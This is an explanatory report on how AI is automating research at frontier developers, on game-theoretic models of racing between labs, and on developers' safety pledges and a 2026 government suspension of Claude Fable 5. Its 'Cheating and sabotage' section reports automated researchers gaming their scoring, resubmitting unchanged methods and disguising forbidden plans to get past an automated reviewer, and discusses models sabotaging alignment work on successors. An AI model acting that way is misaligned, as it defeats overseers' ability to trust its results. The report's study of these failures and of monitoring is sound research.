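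Developers also decide what their AI systems work on, and Carlsmith proposes directing much of this AI labour towards safety. On Anthropic's figures, doubling safety's share of research computing from 6 to 12 percent would reduce capability work's share by only about one-sixteenth, from 94 to 88 percent. If the diminishing returns in Gan's scenario apply, though, doubling the computing power would make safety research only about a quarter faster.

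But computing power may not be what limits safety research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic says the 6 percent understates its effort because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models does. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic also counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

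A developer can also make its models less useful for capability research. Anthropic says in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), that it has limited how well Claude helps with frontier model development, such as building systems for large training runs. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison also quotes, objects that a company calling for a slowdown should stop its own staff from using its best model. Anthropic instead lets its staff use that model, and it relies on Claude more each month.

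### How fast capability research is changing

Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

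Anthropic warns against treating the 52× figure as the speedup to expect in real training, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison between models is more informative, but the task is close to ideal for an automated researcher because it has a fixed goal and an automatic score.

Models have improved less at deciding what to do next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various Claude models what they would have done. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with the researchers' choices. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But on 127 other occasions, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

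Anthropic's broadest measure is its R&D Automation Index, described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to the company definition quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. It didn't reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

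To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. One instance of Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and another rated how automated it was. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures, which would help because Claude is rating its own contribution.

The jump to 26 percent may also overstate how much the AI improved. More than 90 percent of the work is now at or above AL3, the level at which the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised all of them to AL4.

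The headline figure doesn't separate safety from capability, but the computing shares allow a rough comparison. If AI drove a quarter of all research computing in the sample week, and 12 percent of that quarter went to safety, then AI drove half of safety's computing and only 23 percent of capability's. By this measure, safety research would be about twice as automated as capability research. But capability's total probably includes large training runs that people planned, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much of the thinking AI does in each field.

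### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The best evidence that AI can speed up safety research also comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between what the weak model could do alone and what the strong model could do if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

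A larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models. These included deception, reward hacking, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, shared results and tried again. Each attempt could use one chip for about 30 minutes.

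Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A method that raised a model's score from 60 to 90 percent closed 75 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, so a method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 60 percent. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

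In its summary, Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results make it unlikely that the agents had only learned to do well on particular tests.

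For comparison, 28 people averaging two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the automated methods closed an average of 85 percent of the gap over several runs, while the human ideas closed 20 percent.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't test or revise it. The agents could try repeatedly, and their result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which favours them even if their methods are no better. If all 150 methods truly closed 50 percent of the gap and measurement error had a standard deviation of five points, the best would appear to close about 63 percent. The scoring also put untested ideas at a disadvantage. On three of the seven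 failures, every human idea either scored zero or failed the capability check.

The study shows more clearly that trial and error has become cheap. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of the training chips. At the study's rate of $150 an hour, one human researcher costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose what to measure, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine the results. People may not need to suggest where to start, since agents that began with a human idea did no better than those that chose their own.

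### Easy failures and hard ones

All ten failures are well known, and researchers can measure them in minutes. The failures that worry people most may be rare, new, or visible only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues say that in that case safety could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If each attempt took five days to test, five agents could try about 30 methods in a month, compared with more than 2,000 at the pace of the August study. Capability research will also slow down as tasks get longer, but it is usually easier to tell whether an agent has finished a long task than whether it behaved well throughout.

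In an experiment closer to a hard case, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72 percent.

A weaker model can therefore do useful work on a stronger one, but this test was narrow. The score came from simulated conversations of the same kind that Sonnet 5 was optimising for, and covered only the ten known failures. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Nobody knows whether the method would work with a much larger gap in ability, or whether the improvement would survive the further training a commercial model goes through.

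### Cheating and sabotage

A monitor found the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and their reasoning usually revealed their intentions.

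Deliberate sabotage would be more dangerous. A misaligned model that helped to align its successor could pass on its own aims, or hide evidence of a flaw they share. Chan and colleagues suggest testing for this by telling a model to sabotage experiments or falsify results in a copy of the company's research environment, and counting how often its overseers notice. This tests whether the company would catch sabotage, but not whether the model would attempt it without being told to, so Chan and colleagues also want companies to record every real attempt.

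Catching such attempts gets harder as the work grows. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Software checks every action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in a month. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of those. Nearly all the oversight of automated research is therefore automated too. Using teams of agents may add to the problem, since Anthropic has found that they produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

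### No runaway so far

Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Some of the company's other figures suggest a much larger speedup. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and in a March survey the median researcher reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI.

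Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the productivity gain. Even a real gain in one activity may not speed up the whole company much, by Amdahl's law. If writing code were half of the work and became eight times as fast, the work as a whole would be only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck.

Faster research doesn't have to lead to runaway acceleration either. The feedback sustains itself only if each gain in research speed produces another gain at least as large. If each gain produced another half its size, a 10 percent gain would lead to a further 5 percent, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of about 20 percent. Anthropic's figures show that the feedback exists, but not how strong it is.

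### Alarms for the speed of progress

In their safety frameworks, developers already treat a sudden acceleration in AI progress as a danger in itself. OpenAI's threshold is a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automated research. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without giving a number.

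*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum threshold, which a company would cross if its models improved at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. Three months at that speed bring 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual. A year at double speed also brings 12 extra months, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds allow about the same amount of extra progress if "several months" means three.

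The test compares a company's latest model with an earlier one on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. If $C$ is a model's score and $t$ its release date, the rate of improvement between the two models is

$$r = \frac{C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}}{t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}}}$$

On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The rate between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 16.4 points a year, so progress had become 2.66 times as fast, well short of the fivefold threshold. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

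Progress was still unusually fast. At 2.66 times the trend, it exceeded the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, although the measurement covered only about four months and the calculation can't show how much of the increase was due to automated research. Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress may justify extra safety measures whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for every other danger.

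They also admit that their alarm would go off late. It measures the improvement that led to a new model, so it doesn't include what that model can add to the next round of research. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower, and outside auditors would have to check for that.

A threshold of this kind covers only capability, so whether a company has crossed it doesn't show whether its safety research is keeping up. To compare the two, Chan and colleagues suggest asking safety teams and capability teams how much AI speeds up their work, and testing models on both kinds of research. Most existing tests cover software engineering, so someone would first have to write more tests for safety research.

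## Why competing developers protect too little

When developers decide how much of their research to devote to safety, they have to consider what their competitors will do. Even a developer that fully understands the danger may take more risk than it would without competitors, because caution could let a less careful rival win. Researchers have built formal models to study how competition changes the risk and what might reduce it.

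### The simplest race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Whatever precautions the losers took, the winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

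A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when $e = 0$, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when $e = 1$.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by $1/\mu$ times that amount, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the races the team would have won anyway, which are $1/n$ of them. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

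$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to 1 or more, the teams choose full safety.

Suppose two bitter rivals, with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, both start at full safety. If one cuts safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by a point. The cut adds a point of risk only in the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning safely by half a point. Both teams therefore gain by cutting safety until $s$ has fallen to one half. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team has a 25 percent chance of winning safely, compared with 50 percent if both had stayed at full safety.

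The chance of disaster is 80 percent with five such teams and zero with two teams and half the enmity. It is also zero if capability matters twice as much ($\mu = 2$), because the teams then gain too little by cutting corners.

Less obviously, knowing more can increase the risk. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two bitter rivals know their own capabilities, or everyone's. When all teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by $e$, so a leader that is only 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival chooses a safety level of 0.2. Teams that don't know the race is close have no reason to lower their safety level in response.

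Developers can hardly avoid knowing something about their own progress, so the more important question is whether they should also know about their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues find that this knowledge increases risk when enmity between developers is at its highest, but can reduce it when enmity is low. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that it usually reduces risk. In their model, rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close.

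### The prize and the shared danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only how careful to be. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan applies the hazard law described earlier to three labs that instead choose how fast to develop AI. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for capability research. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

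A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' businesses. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps its business and one also wins commercial leadership, which is worth three times as much as one lab's business. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning leadership. A lab that finishes a year before two rivals that finish together has a 55 percent chance, compared with one in three if all three finish at the same time.

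Competition makes the labs move faster for two reasons. Each lab wants to win the prize before the others do, although the industry as a whole earns the same whoever wins. Each lab's speed also endangers all three businesses, but the lab considers only the risk to its own.

To see how these combine, consider one more month of delay. It costs a racing lab 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because later income is worth less, and another 2.5 percent because its chance of the prize falls. The total is 2.75 percent. Since the lab counts only a third of the harm its speed causes, it accepts the delay only if the month would remove three times as much hazard, or about 8.3 percent. In symbols, the hazard removed has to be at least

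$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi = 3(0.0025) + 0.075 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.0825$$

where $N$ is the number of labs, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together, so no lab's odds change, and the rule accounts for the harm to all three. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it removes just 0.25 percent, one thirty-third as much.

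| Case in Gan's model | Computing power for capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab restrains itself | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for the others | about 20 months for the others | 57% |
| Three labs race, with 25% for safety | 75% | about 16 months | 53.6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
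| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

(The two approximate times come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

The 18 months and the 75 percent are again the AI Futures Project's assumptions, and Gan chose $\kappa$ so that the labs would race at that pace. The model adds the comparison with a common rule, under which the labs nearly halt capability research for years and rely on growing computing power for the remaining progress. If the racing labs' risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, so there is much less to gain from coordination.

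Removing either cause would slow the race a great deal. Without a prize for speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If the labs still competed for the prize but counted all the harm from their own speed, it would fall to 33 percent. The two causes compound because labs count only a third of the harm, which triples the effect of every private reason to hurry, including the prize.

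### Why partial measures achieve little

If a regulator makes every lab use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, five times the usual share, speed becomes less dangerous. The labs therefore raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 percent.

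One lab's restraint also reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If a single lab adopts the common rule's pace, its contribution to the hazard almost disappears, but the other two labs keep going. They slow down a little, from 50 to 35 percent, because each now has only one serious competitor. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. The restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals and has roughly a 1 percent chance of winning the prize.

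Mergers would reduce the risk in this model. Two labs would race at 11 percent and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four would race at 95 percent and face an 81 percent chance. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab brings its own hazard, the labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises from one lab to five in every case Gan calculates.

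Full sharing of findings works much better. If every lab published its capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead, so none could win the prize by moving faster. Extra research by one lab would bring every lab's arrival forward and add to a danger they all share, so each lab would weigh benefit against harm in the same proportion as the industry as a whole. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to.

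Real publication is slower and less complete than the model assumes. Gan notes that a lab that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes, that labs could do their most valuable research in private, and that foreign rivals would also read the findings. The model also covers only loss of control. Publishing everything would give criminals the same findings and leave defenders less time to prepare for misuse.

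Limited sharing might still be useful in bargaining. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard falls within a certain range.

### When rivals might hold back

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one pace and keeps to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate $g$, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Both firms face a hazard that would end their profits, but only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate $\alpha$ and shrinks with its rival's at rate $\beta$.

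The firms can race at top speed or "pace", which means advancing along the threshold. If both race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$. If the hazard is smaller than this, racing is worth the danger and pacing can't last. A leader that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of $(1-g)\alpha$. If the hazard is larger than that, the leader is still better off slowing down, and constant racing is no longer stable. If the hazard is between these two values, each firm will do whatever the other does.

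With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $g = 0.5$ and a constant hazard above the threshold, firms race if the hazard is below 0.5, and constant racing breaks down if it is above 1. If safety progress speeds up to $g = 0.9$, these limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A hazard of 0.3, which was too low to sustain pacing, is now high enough to rule out constant racing. Faster safety progress helps because it makes the safe pace nearly as profitable as the dangerous one.

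Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its internal models for a year can spend that year racing and build a lead before its rival responds. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing can last only if the rival can respond soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by having outside evaluators work inside the company.

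When firms can respond to each other's decisions, knowing each other's progress lets them punish cheating, which gives them a reason not to cheat. *Racing to the Precipice* seems to conflict with this because it finds that such knowledge is dangerous, but the teams in its model make only one decision and cannot respond to what a rival does.

Developers may also keep racing because they don't trust each other to stop. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why two firms with this attitude might still not stop. Each is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If trust is low, both race until a disaster occurs. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can backfire at first, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's stop has less to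 lose by waiting for the rival to stop first.

### Safety research that leads to more risk

Better safety research can lead developers to take more risk, an effect called risk compensation. Suppose a developer can release a powerful model with a 20 percent chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 2 percent chance, and chooses the weaker one. Researchers then cut the powerful model's risk to 10 percent, and the developer decides to release it instead. The public now faces a 10 percent chance of disaster rather than 2 percent, even though the research halved the powerful model's risk.

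In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show how safety research can make a disaster more likely in a race between two states. Each state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. In an example with fairly low enmity, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can hold back, and above 20 percent the leader can too. Research that lowers the risk from just above 17 percent to just below it therefore makes an eventual disaster more likely. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements always help.

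Safety research can lead developers to go faster even without competition, but competition often makes this effect worse, according to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which draws on an August 2022 working paper by Trager and co-authors. The effect requires that developers are going slower than they could. A commenter on the forum post *Notes on risk compensation* doubts that they are. If developers are already going as fast as they can, safety research can't speed them up, so it simply makes everyone safer.

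That objection doesn't fit every case. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, so a technique that fixed the behaviour might have led to its release. Anthropic likewise developed its classifiers to make wide release possible. Such releases add risk overall if the stronger model brings more danger than the safeguards remove.

In Gan's model, risk compensation cancels only part of the benefit of more productive safety research. If each month of safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge and labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because labs speed up in response, it falls only to 66 percent. This is still a much better result than in the worst cases in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

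### How far to trust the models

In all of these models, a developer gains from being ahead, but nobody has measured how much. If a head start matters half as much as Gan assumes, the racing labs take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. If it matters twice as much, they take under 15 months and the chance is 81 percent. Arriving first would be less valuable if customers switched easily to whichever AI model was best at the moment.

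*Cooperating against Catastrophe* and *Prizes, Shared Hazard* also assume that competitors know the hazard and agree on it. Real developers disagree about it, and the least worried one may determine how fast the others go. In the example with limits of 0.5 and 1, suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.3 and the other believes it is 0.8. The first firm will race whatever its rival does. The second would be willing to pace, but against a rival that always races, it does best to race too.

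Another weakness of Gan's model is that labs can't choose their safety effort. If they could, they would shift computing power from serving customers to safety, because the payoff they maximise doesn't include income from customers. The model may therefore exaggerate the danger of racing, but real developers need that income and might not make the same choice. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams choose only their safety level and can't invest more to become faster.

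In each model, competition can make well-informed developers take risks that leave all of them worse off. This result doesn't depend on the exact numbers used, but the 75 and 5.8 percent figures do, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts.

### The case for a careful leader

If only the winner's precautions count, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, a careful developer has a good reason to try to win. A larger lead also leaves more room for caution. In the paper's model, when all developers know each other's capabilities and enmity is at its highest, a developer whose lead grows from 0.2 to 0.6 can triple its safety level and still win. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* similarly argues that if extra capability brings diminishing returns, a more powerful developer will put more into safety. But the effect is weaker in practice, because advances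 leak to rivals through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which uses a similar race model, it is usually better to subsidise the more careful developer when its rival sees almost no danger. When the two differ less in how worried they are, it isn't clear which one to support.

Governments hear a national version of the argument, that the United States should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. AGI here means AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries hold back, each scores 3, and if both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does.

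They reply that these payoffs leave out much of the danger to the winner. A country that wins could still lose control of its AI, or face a preventive attack from a rival that fears permanent domination. They list five kinds of catastrophic risk that rest largely on different assumptions, so ruling out one does little to rule out the others. If racing created an independent 5 percent chance of each, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest.

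Suppose these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2 and of a mutual race from 2 to 1. A country then does best to hold back if its rival holds back (3 rather than 2), but it should still race if its rival is certain to race (1 rather than 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted in that situation. However, they consider such certainty implausible and point out that a country can influence whether its rival races. Han and co-authors warn that even a mistaken belief in a race can lead people to cut corners on safety.

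A modest lead can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* argues that a capable state somewhat behind a bitter enemy may gamble on an unsafe technology because it can't win any other way, and that the risk falls if the state catches up. A careful leader is therefore safest with a lead too large for its rivals to overcome by cutting corners. Few developers can count on such a lead, and several competitors can each believe they are the careful one.

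### Customers, courts and insurers

Customers may avoid a developer whose agents delete their files, and courts may make it pay for the damage. Safety can therefore benefit a developer, though models of AI races mostly treat it as a cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in safety for many types of accident, but that the short-term race for market dominance limits this investment, even where investing more would serve a company's long-term interests.

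Liability works best for harms a company could afford to pay for. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion in damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses. The developer would have little financial reason to care whether the damage was $500 billion or $5 trillion. Liability would give it even less reason to prevent a catastrophe that left no working courts.

Insurance could make developers pay for some of the risk in advance, if insurers charged careless developers more. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. Members could use it to police one another, set minimum standards and collaborate on safety research. Because they would share the cost of each other's accidents, each would have a financial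 reason to object when another neglected safety. But a mutual couldn't pay out after a catastrophe that ruined all its members at once.

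## What developers have done when safety cost them time

The race models predict that developers will take too little care when care slows them down and their rivals keep going. In 2026 several developers had to choose between safety and speed, and their own documents record much of what they did.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause development for safety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. The company originally said it would temporarily stop training stronger models "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

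Version 3.0 of the policy, released on February 24, 2026, no longer contains that commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing safeguards but turned some planned ones, such as a demanding RAND security standard, into recommendations for the whole industry.

Until then, compliance had been manageable. Anthropic (2026) says that it developed its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons to comply with the policy, and that it put that level of safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. It expected the next levels to be much harder. RAND says that meeting one of its standards, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, is "currently not possible". Doing so would probably need help from national security agencies.

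Anthropic gives two other reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its tests couldn't show clearly when a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic couldn't make a strong claim that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Governments had also moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. The announcement doesn't mention the pause pledge, but Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it had dropped the pledge because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

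Anthropic has replaced the pledge with published safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside reviewers examine in some circumstances. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* describes developers that behave in much the same way, since the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

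Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promise worthless. An Anthropic employee replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The employee concedes that people could easily get the impression that the commitments were binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic staff said the policy was binding.

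A pledge that nobody can keep offers no protection, and Anthropic says it rejected the option of keeping its pledge in name only by setting the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply. But it gave up the pledge just as it expected compliance to become burdensome, which is when a pledge matters most. This fits the race models well, and it is a reason to trust other voluntary promises less as they become harder to keep.

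### Promises that depend on rivals

Other developers had already made their safety requirements conditional. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the model is "Critical". But if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment, and it would have to stay more protective than the competitor.

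Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whether the company follows the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations in the field adopt similar ones.

Such clauses make some sense for misuse. Developers' safeguards differ about a hundredfold in strength, so a refusal by OpenAI may prevent little harm and lose it a customer, since the user can go to a developer with weaker safeguards. But the clauses can also spread carelessness, because each developer that drops a safeguard can make it easier for the next to justify doing the same.

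The case is weaker for models that misbehave on their own. Containing OpenAI's agents reduces the danger of their breaking out of a sandbox, however careless a competitor is. In Gan's model, one lab that restrains itself still achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

OpenAI didn't invoke its clause when it explained its handling of GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026, but it was already planning to replace the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was rewriting the document, which mostly dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

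### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

In June 2026, a government order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for about 18 days, and Anthropic objected to the order. The company had released the model on June 9 together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was limited to a small number of trusted partners.

Anthropic had already made sacrifices for unusually strict safeguards. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number working on the model's cyber safeguards. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, because this made it harder for an attacker to get dangerous ones through. It required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and it says it lost goodwill as a result.

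On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using two of the company's models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

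The order followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak. Anthropic understood the technique to be essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company warned that if the government recalled models over jailbreaks this narrow, hardly any developer could release a new one.

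This is mostly Anthropic's account, and the company had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look minor. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic says government testers at CAISI agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the incident.

To address the jailbreak, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

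A weakness in the safeguards therefore triggered the suspension, but the government decided how much the weakness mattered. Fable 5 was among the best-protected models on the market, so a developer with strong safeguards can still lose sales this way.

### How the government treated GPT-5.6 Sol

The government had a milder form of the same concern about OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked for a limited launch. On June 26, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI executives told reporters that they sent the White House a list of customers and got feedback, but couldn't explain how officials made their decisions, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

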